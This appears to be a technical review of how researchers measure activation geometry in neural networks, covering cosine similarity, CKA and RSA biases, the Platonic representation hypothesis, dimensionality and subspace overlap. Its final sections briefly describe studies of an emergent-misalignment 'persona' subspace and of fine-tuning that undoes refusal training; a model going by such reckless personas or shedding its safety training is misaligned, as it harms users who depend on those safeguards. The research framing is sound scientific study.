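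Setting the four massive values in layer 2 to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their average values left it at 69%. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular input. A researcher can therefore ignore them when comparing inputs, but an intervention that sets them to zero may harm the model's performance for reasons unrelated to the feature under study.

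A massive activation at one token distorts measurements based on squared length more than the average cosine similarity between tokens. If the first of 100 tokens has an activation of length 1,000 and the rest have unrelated activations of length 10, the first accounts for 99% of the total squared length, so one direction seems to dominate the whole set. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version of this and observe the effect in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the example, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs of tokens include the first one, so the average cosine hardly changes. Massive values at the first token therefore can't explain high cosine similarity between ordinary tokens.

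### Newer models

These patterns persist in more recent models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models on the same sentences in ten languages. In the layers where languages seemed to overlap most, random pairs had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99. It was 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, but two principal components held 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while it took 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. A high average cosine therefore doesn't imply that the activations vary in only a few directions. Anisotropy also doesn't seem to make a model worse, since the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families were the most anisotropic by these measures and the best at applying skills learned in English to other languages.

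Massive activations also remain common. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed nearly every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of those tokens developed massive values. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text and pushes it in a consistent direction, which an early MLP then amplifies. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the onset to a single coordinate of that MLP's input, in a fixed position for each model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that the values in Gemma 3 can exceed about 65,500, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can store.

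The size of these values depends on the architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved predictions.

Cosine similarity also depends on which of a model's activations are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, an architecture that summarises text in a running state instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had cosines of about 0.9999 with one another, but averaging the same model's token outputs over each sentence gave a mean cosine of 0.453.

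### Rescaling can change every cosine

A recommender system's predictions may not determine the cosines between its vectors, just as a language model's predictions don't determine the angles among its unembedding vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict interest from the inner product. For example, a user (2, 1) has scores of 3 and 1 for the items (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying every item's first coordinate by 3 and dividing every user's by 3 changes the user to (2/3, 1) and the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The scores are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8.

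Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, determines whether training fixes the scale. One common penalty applies to the product of the user-side and item-side weight matrices. This rescaling leaves the product unchanged, so every rescaled version scores equally well in training. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another common penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the fixed values are the best measure of similarity.

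*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) correctly replies that the problem disappears if training normalises every vector to length 1. Steck and colleagues also suggest training on the cosine directly. Their derivations cover only linear models, although they expect similar or larger problems in deep ones. In a transformer, the freedom to rescale coordinates isn't exact, because the layers divide each activation by its length. Stretching one coordinate therefore changes the scaled values of all the others, and later weights can't fully undo that. Still, next-token prediction doesn't directly train a model's cosines to measure similarity.

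### Similar activations, different predictions

Two activations with a high cosine similarity can also produce different outputs. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Suppose a model's output is one of two words, with unembedding vectors (0, 5) and (0, −5). The first activation gives the first word a probability above 99.99%, and the second activation gives the second word the same probability. The large shared coordinate dominates the cosine but has no effect on the output, because both unembedding vectors are zero in that coordinate.

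In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) looked for something similar in words such as "bank". They compared activations for the same word in two contexts at every layer of GPT-2-small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which next words the model would predict from it.

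In Qwen, the median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. In Llama, it rose from 0.48 to 0.55, then fell back to 0.48. But the gap between the predicted next words kept growing through the late layers. When Scott and colleagues copied a late-layer activation from one context into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the source context.

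So the activations move partly back together while the predictions move apart, but the activations don't become nearly identical, since a distance of 0.48 is a cosine of only 0.52. For Llama, the late-layer distance between the same words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", was 0.19, so the cosine did reflect a difference between the ambiguous words. Scott and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline for unrelated words, so part of the late decline could come from a general change in how close together activations are. The effect of copying late activations is also unsurprising, because few layers remain to alter the result.

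The choice of sentences is a more serious weakness. Scott and colleagues list "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" among the pairs for all three models. These sentences are identical up to and including "pen", and the models process text from left to right, so the activation at "pen" must be the same in both. Pairs like this can't show how a model separates two meanings. The study also doesn't compare different sentences that use a word in the same sense. Such a comparison would show how much of the distance comes from the rest of the sentence.

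### What each correction can wrongly remove

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs. That is a reasonable test for word meaning, but it doesn't show which differences the model uses.

*Centring* subtracts the mean activation. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), it reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in the small language model Pythia-160m. It doesn't help when a rogue dimension varies widely, which is why it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. It also removes whatever the whole sample has in common, including any component that reflects the language if every sentence is in French.

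Centring can appear to help overall while making the relevant comparisons worse. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring raised the correlation between the model's geometry and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 across all demographic groups. But the relevant comparisons were between groups of the same type, and for these the correlation fell in all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375.

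The choice of sample used to compute the mean can create similarity between unrelated tokens. In the 100-token example above, the first token's length of 1,000 gives the mean a length of about 10. Subtracting that mean adds the same offset of length 10 to every ordinary token, which raises the cosine between unrelated tokens from 0 to about 0.5. Leaving the first token out of the sample avoids this. Very small samples cause the opposite error. For example, centring three orthogonal vectors of equal length lowers the cosine between each pair from 0 to −0.5.

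*Standardising* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, improving results everywhere except in BERT's early layers. But a coordinate may vary widely because it carries an important feature, and standardising shrinks it to the same scale as one with only slight noise. The result also depends on the choice of axes, which is awkward when features lie along directions that combine many coordinates. Whitening avoids this by rescaling along the principal axes, but it amplifies directions with little variance.

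*Rank correlation* replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the activation, so no outlier can dominate. This improved the match with human ratings in every layer, though often by less than standardising did. But it also discards magnitude, so the activations (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 50) become identical, even if the 50 means that a feature is strongly present.

The results of removing the top principal components after centring depend heavily on how many are removed, and removing seven still left a poor match in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. This correction can also delete a real feature, such as the language of the text, when that feature dominates the variance. In other cases, language lies outside the top components. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language in layers of Qwen3 where the top two components held 98% of the variance.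 The probes performed at chance on those two components and reached 96–99% accuracy on the rest.

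## What does it show that two models have similar similarity structure?

Two models have different coordinates, so researchers compare their similarity matrices because they can't compare their activations directly. Two models can both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "bridge", and match on thousands of other pairs, without having learned the same features. The match can also come from the width of the models, the choice of inputs, or one simple feature that dominates the similarities. Two networks can also perform the same task with quite different matrices.

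### Scoring the agreement

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. A researcher runs the same inputs through both models, builds a similarity matrix for each, and correlates the entries above the diagonal of one matrix with the matching entries of the other. Suppose the three pairs formed by three inputs have similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 in the other. The correlation is 0.99. Many studies use rank correlation, which depends only on how each model orders the pairs by similarity and is exactly 1 in this example.

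*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) works on inner products. Put one model's activations for n inputs in the rows of a table X and the other model's in the rows of Y, and subtract the mean from each column. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the inner products for every pair of inputs, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs i and j. This is just the cosine similarity between the two matrices, with each read as one long list of numbers.

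For example, suppose a model gives four inputs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating all four by 45 degrees, or making them all five times longer, leaves the CKA with the original at 1. Adding the same vector to all of them also leaves it at 1, because CKA centres the activations. Doubling only the first coordinate lowers the CKA to 0.86, and multiplying that coordinate by ten lowers the CKA to 0.71. As with cosine similarity, this kind of rescaling need not change what the network computes.

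RSA is also unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling and, when it uses distances, by shifting all activations by the same vector. Quite different codes can produce the same matrix, so *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (2018) objects to the claim that a brain area "uses a representation similar to" a model's when only their matrices match. A match shows that the two systems separate the inputs to similar degrees, but it shows very little about how either one encodes them.

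### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) draws the boldest conclusion from such comparisons. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real things.

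Their main measure is *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, they find the ten most similar inputs according to each model and calculate the fraction that appear on both lists. They applied this to 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned images from Wikipedia, finding each picture's neighbours with the vision model and each caption's neighbours with the language model. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and also scored better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

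The highest agreement between a text model and an image model was about 0.16, which means they shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 items, chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

They also give reasons to expect convergence. A model that must solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. For an idealised world they have a proof. It concerns *contrastive* learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. Under some conditions, the inner product of two learned vectors equals, up to a constant, the *pointwise mutual information*:

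log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one image and one caption, the co-occurrence statistics are the same for images and captions, so both learners end up with the same similarities.

This resembles Nava and Wyart's explanation of the word hierarchy, where the geometry follows from which words appear together. It would explain why the similarity matrices match without implying that the two networks process their inputs in the same way. The proof also needs the one-to-one correspondence, but real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that more detailed captions raised the alignment.

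### Why wide models look alike by chance

Uncorrected CKA can be high even when two models have nothing in common. Suppose both models' activations are independent random noise, with d coordinates each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry of K is the squared length of an activation, which averages d. An off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated activations, which has mean 0 and variance d.

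In the numerator, the off-diagonal products average 0, because the entries of K and L are independent. The n diagonal products average d² each, for a total of nd². In the denominator, each sum of squares gets n(d² + 2d) from the diagonal and n(n − 1)d from everything else, which adds up to nd(n + d + 1). Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d + 1)] = d / (n + d + 1)

With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, two sets of pure noise have a CKA of 0.80. It would take about 400,000 inputs to reduce it to 0.01.

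The bias comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself. They are large and positive in any model, and with few inputs they outweigh the rest. If the variance is uneven across directions (anisotropy), the same calculation replaces d, the number of dimensions, with an effective number of dimensions. For activations that behave as if they had 50 dimensions, 1,000 inputs would give a chance score of only 0.05. Anisotropy therefore reduces this bias, and adding noise in all directions increases it. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding such noise to activations, or shuffling which items belong together, raised uncorrected CKA while destroying the real correspondence.

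The *debiased* estimator leaves out the diagonal. Let K̃ and L̃ be the matrices of inner products before centring, with zeros on the diagonal, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. Then

H(K, L) = [Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ kᵢ)(Σ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / [n(n − 3)]

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

The first term compares the similarities between different inputs, and the other two centre them without bringing the diagonal back in. For unrelated data, H(K, L) averages exactly zero, so the debiased score can be slightly negative.

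Debiased CKA works well in practice. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 dimensions with others of 10 to 250,000 dimensions. Uncorrected CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, according to the formula above adapted for unequal widths. The debiased scores correctly showed no similarity at any width. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) shuffled the pairing of 25,000 real inputs and got debiased scores no higher than 0.0005.

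Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but brain recordings capture only some of the neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that this partial sampling adds a further bias, which grows with the dimensionality of the neural code, and corrects for it.

### Does the convergence survive better controls?

Larger models are usually wider, so if the similarity score expected by chance grows with width, larger models can appear to converge when they don't. They also have more layers. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

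Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects at once. They shuffle which caption goes with which image, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and again take the best match over all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times to find the scores the procedure gives when captions and images don't correspond. They then rescale the raw score so that the score only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. If that threshold is 0.85, for instance, a raw score of 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.33.

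Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The number of dimensions was up to eight times the number of inputs, a ratio at which noise alone would give an uncorrected CKA of 0.89. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability ranking fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

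But with only 1,024 items in the set, a picture of a car may count as the nearest neighbour of another car simply because there is no better match. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million items. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but most of the matches they inspected in the large sets were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed. Agreement between two language models or two vision models remained at 0.35 to 0.62.

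When Koepke and colleagues instead set the neighbourhood at 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection, the agreement between images and text held steady. The earlier studies used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so the agreement they found was about broad categories.

The tendency for more capable models to align more closely also looks weaker. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, in the original set-up. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the 2024 models predicted newer models' alignment less accurately than using the newer models' average for every model. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

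They also used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with a long generated caption for each photograph. Vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as two vision models did when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much by RSA. CKA gives most weight to the largest directions of variation, so this again suggests agreement on the broad layout. The match was best, at 0.75, when they kept only the top three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they kept all directions. However, RSA within single classes reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, about the same as for class averages (0.79 between vision and language models, against 0.94 between vision models). That doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the disagreement is mostly about fine detail, and I would put more weight on the experiment with 15 million items.

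*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the Aristotelian reading on different grounds. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the contrast between their scores. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the inputs into a *minimum spanning tree*, the network of links that joins every point with the least total length, and counts how many links the trees of two models share. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also generally rose with model size. When links counted only if their lengths were similar in both models, the trend flattened for both the local and global measures.

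The models seem to agree more on which items belong together than on how far apart they are. The evidence that this agreement is global is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may explain much of the 0.968 correlation between the tree score and the neighbour score.

The similarity structures of language models match one another much more closely than they match those of vision models. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, six language models ranked the similarities of captions within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, used one model's structure to predict another's. They measured how a word's activation moves when the prompt changes from a neutral one to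 another, such as one about the feelings that the word evokes. To predict the movement of a new word in model B, they averaged the movements of other words in B, weighting each by how similarly it and the new word moved in model A. The predictions were better than chance.

A successful prediction on new words is stronger evidence than a high similarity score. Hu, Niu and Varma also used debiased CKA with shuffled controls, and found that models that did better on a knowledge test tended to agree more with their strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78). They acknowledge that better models may also have better training data. Models trained on much the same text could share this structure for that reason alone.

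Results outside text and images are mixed. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp, using recordings from six people watching a television series. Models whose activations were better for decoding standard EEG markers were more alike, but larger models weren't consistently more alike. The models that were better for decoding also aligned more closely overall with language models, but not consistently with vision models. Neighbour agreement showed no consistent pattern.

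These tests are evidence that language models share a good deal of structure, and that image and text models share a set of broad categories. They don't support the claim that models converge on one representation of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without an independent account of what makes an activation represent one thing and not another, we can't use an alignment score to distinguish representation from spurious correlation.

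### A simple feature can dominate the score

Shuffling the inputs can show whether two similarity matrices have anything in common, but not how much of their computation the networks share, because features differ in how much variance they account for.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). The easy feature was the value of a single entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The trained networks reported both perfectly on new lists, and both features had the same role in the output. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%.

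This strongly affects CKA. Suppose a network stores two independent features, each equally often +1 or −1, and the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one. Ignoring all other variance, the network's CKA with a network that stores only the easy feature is 10/√(10² + 1²) = 0.995. With a network that stores only the hard feature, it is 1/√(10² + 1²) = 0.10. CKA weights each feature by the square of its variance, so the hard feature contributes almost nothing to the score even though it determines half of the network's outputs. This is the reverse of the earlier example of the unread language axis, where a prominent property had no effect on the output.

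Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show the same problem with RSA in trained networks. Networks that computed both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to one another. In a version with several tasks, networks trained only on hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs, even though the networks trained on easy tasks couldn't do the hard ones at all.

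The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. It also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods need different intermediate results, and no rotation turns one set into the other. A low similarity score between two networks is therefore poor evidence that they compute different things.

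Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example of this: *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. The stored numbers look unrelated to the inputs, but the system still computes the right function. No trained network is known to do anything so extreme. Lampinen and colleagues accept that similarity analysis still gives useful information, but they argue that it is biased towards features that are simple, common or learned early.

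### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks that process the same inputs can have similar similarity matrices even before training. A wide layer of random weights roughly preserves the inner products among its inputs, up to a common scale. Two such layers with different random weights will therefore have nearly the same similarity matrix, which approximates that of the raw data.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found much the same in image networks. In one test, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on a late layer of an untrained network identified each letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Trained networks also resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task.

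Gröger and colleagues' correction doesn't separate similarity that comes from the inputs from similarity that comes from learning. Shuffling destroys both, so both count as real. Comparing the trained pair with an untrained pair of the same architecture would separate them. The problem is less serious between images and captions than between two language models that read the same sentences, because pixels and words have little raw similarity in common.

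The choice of inputs can also make different features look the same. Suppose one network responds only to colour and another only to shape, and a researcher shows them red circles and blue squares. Both networks separate the pictures into the same two groups, and their CKA is 1. Adding equal numbers of red squares and blue circles brings it down to 0.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that RSA has led to contradictory findings, especially in comparisons between primate vision and neural networks. Their simulations in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024) show that two systems that classify objects in different ways can easily get a high RSA score when the images have correlations of this kind. They suggest this is one reason networks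 that match brain data well still fail to reproduce most findings from psychological experiments on vision. They propose varying the images deliberately, as with the red squares above.

The choice of inputs also affects comparisons between vision and language models. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) scored each image by how similarly different vision models represented it. Selecting images by this score raised or lowered the alignment between vision and language models, so an alignment score describes two models on a particular set of inputs.

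### The same function with a different matrix

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a clear example of the opposite error, in which equivalent codes look different. The example has four neurons that respond to compass directions, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative.

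If the preferences are north, east, south and west, each of those four inputs activates exactly one neuron, and the similarity between any two of them is 0. If all the preferences are turned by 45 degrees, north activates two neurons at about 0.71 each. East activates one of those neurons and one other, also at about 0.71, so the similarity between north and east is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. For a turn of φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity of neighbouring directions is sin φ cos φ. The CKA between the original and 45-degree versions on these four inputs is 0.82.

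A linear readout can still recover the direction perfectly from either version, with its weights turned to match. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a change leaves the similarity matrix unchanged only if it rotates or reflects the activation space. Turning the compass rotates the inputs but not the activations, because each neuron's output is cut off at zero. They also found that continued training can make a network's code drift between equivalent versions, changing its similarity matrix but not its function, and they show this effect in networks trained on images as well.

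The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If north has a special meaning, the difference between the two codes may matter, and the change in the matrix could be informative.

### A test with known structure

RSA is more informative when researchers compare a network with specific hypotheses rather than with another network. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) does this using toy languages whose structure the researchers designed. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs consists of a unique ID number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". The network has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle", which combine two colours with four shapes.

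Zhao and colleagues wrote down two similarity matrices that the network might learn. In the semantic one, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue square. In the label-only one, inputs with the same label have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. Theory predicts the label-only pattern at the end of training, a state called *neural collapse*, in which all inputs with the same label get the same activation and the activations for the eight labels are equally far apart, forming a regular simplex.

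They correlated both matrices with the inner products of final-layer activations throughout training. The correlation with the semantic matrix rose early, although the labels contained no information that "red circle" and "red square" share a color. Later it fell, and the correlation with the label-only matrix became stronger, especially in larger networks. Earlier layers could keep some of the semantic structure.

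The raw correlations need careful interpretation because the semantic and label-only matrices are themselves correlated, at 5/7 (0.71) when each label has the same number of inputs. A fully collapsed network would therefore have a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic matrix, even though it doesn't distinguish pairs that share a colour from pairs that share no attribute. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, for which the label-only hypothesis predicts no differences, and still found the early semantic structure.

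Neural collapse can also make two networks' similarity structures match when the networks use different features. Because every input has its own ID, one network could solve the task by memorising the 800 IDs and another by combining colour and shape. If both reached full collapse, their final-layer similarity matrices would be identical up to scale, and their CKA would be 1.

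## What does the spread of activations over subspaces show?

A similarity matrix compares whole clouds of activations, but many claims are about only some of a cloud's directions. For example, researchers say that a feature lies in a five-dimensional subspace, or that two abilities use the same subspace or separate ones. To support such claims, they measure how much the activations vary along each direction and how much subspaces overlap. Both measurements depend heavily on the number of inputs and the choice of baseline, and neither can show how many dimensions the network uses.

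### Counting dimensions

The variances along the PCA axes form the *variance spectrum*, and its entries λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The *participation ratio* turns it into an effective number of dimensions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If ten directions each have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, this is 10²/10 = 10. In the earlier PCA example, the variances were 4 and 0.25, which gives 4.25²/16.06 = 1.12, so those points are almost one-dimensional.

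A single number such as the participation ratio can't describe a whole spectrum. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is about 4, but the top four directions together hold only slightly more than half the variance.

The number of inputs limits the result too. Because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions around their mean, nobody can find more than 49 dimensions with 50 sentences, even in a layer with 4,096. The participation ratio falls short well before that limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation that, when every unit is recorded, reduces to

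1/measured ≈ 1/n + 1/true

If the true value is 200, the uncorrected estimate is about 67 with 100 inputs and about 167 with 1,000. Their correction resembles debiased CKA because it leaves out the terms that pair an input with itself. They tested it on Llama 3 with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages, and the corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. Comparing layers on the same inputs is therefore safer than relying on the absolute number.

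Noise instead raises the participation ratio. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and noise adds 0.01 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the ratio rises from 10 to about 245. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for activations averaged over many contexts, where some noise remains after averaging. The size of this noise varied 700-fold across the training runs being compared, so it could easily be mistaken for a difference in dimensionality. Splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between the two sets of averages solves the problem, because independent noise cancels.

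### Measuring overlap

The *projection fraction* of a vector is the share of its squared length that lies inside a subspace. For the vector (3, 4) and the first axis, it is 9/25 = 0.36.

Comparing two subspaces takes several angles, called *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains when the new directions must be perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The floor and a wall of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular. To compute the angles, researchers build two matrices, U and V, one for each subspace, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal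 angles. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) traces this method to Björck and Golub in 1973.

The *subspace overlap* is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are orthogonal, and 0.5 for the floor and a wall of a room. Some papers average the cosines without squaring them, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does for subspaces found by DAS. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space score about 0.05 without squaring and 0.004 with it, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

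### What two unrelated subspaces share

Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector in d dimensions averages 1/d, so a k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the vector's squared length on average. This is also the expected overlap of two random k-dimensional subspaces. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, it is 0.024. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured the angles between random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions and found an average of 88.7 degrees.

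The baseline overlap of 0.024 assumes that activations spread evenly over all the dimensions. If they fill only 200 of them, two random 100-dimensional subspaces within those 200 have an expected overlap of 100/200 = 0.5. An overlap of 0.1 is four times the first baseline, which suggests that the subspaces are shared, but only a fifth of the second, which suggests that they are separate.

Neuroscientists faced this problem when studying how motor cortex prepares and carries out movements. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* used 10,000 random subspaces drawn according to the covariance of the recorded neurons, so they favoured the directions in which the neurons varied most. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* reports that the subspaces for preparation and movement align far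 less than random ones do, both in recordings and in a network model. This is good evidence of separation, because concentrating activity in a few dimensions would have raised the alignment.

The evidence is stronger still when researchers predict the geometry in advance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses training data built from several hidden factors. The researchers worked out a shape for each factor and predicted that the shapes would lie in orthogonal subspaces. A linear map from the activations recovered the shapes, and its error fell along with the loss during training. The shapes were also visible without any fitted map, in two-dimensional views of the relevant subspaces. Random subspaces would also be nearly orthogonal, but they would not contain the predicted shapes.

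A random baseline is usually too easy to beat when testing whether two things share a subspace. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activation gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. These subspaces had a mean overlap of 0.513, 657 times the random level of 4/5,120. But subspaces built in the same way from a contrast in writing style overlapped by 0.801, so a large multiple of the random level isn't specific to personas.

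Nadaf then compared the shared persona subspace with the shared style subspace and found an overlap of 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. That figure is weak evidence that the two are distinct, because unrelated subspaces of this size would lie 99.8% outside each other. Stronger evidence is that personas overlap across domains (0.513) much more than they overlap with style. Nadaf concludes that the persona subspace is distinct but has a stylistic component, which fits the numbers for this one model.

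### The search for a safety subspace

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo that training. Some proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace, which fine-tuning could leave unchanged. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the weights and activations of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

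For each set of activations, they take the subspace spanned by the fewest leading directions that hold a chosen share of the total squared length, such as 90%. They then compute the overlap between two such subspaces, averaged over the dimensions of the smaller one. The overlap expected by chance is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by d, the dimension of the full activation space.

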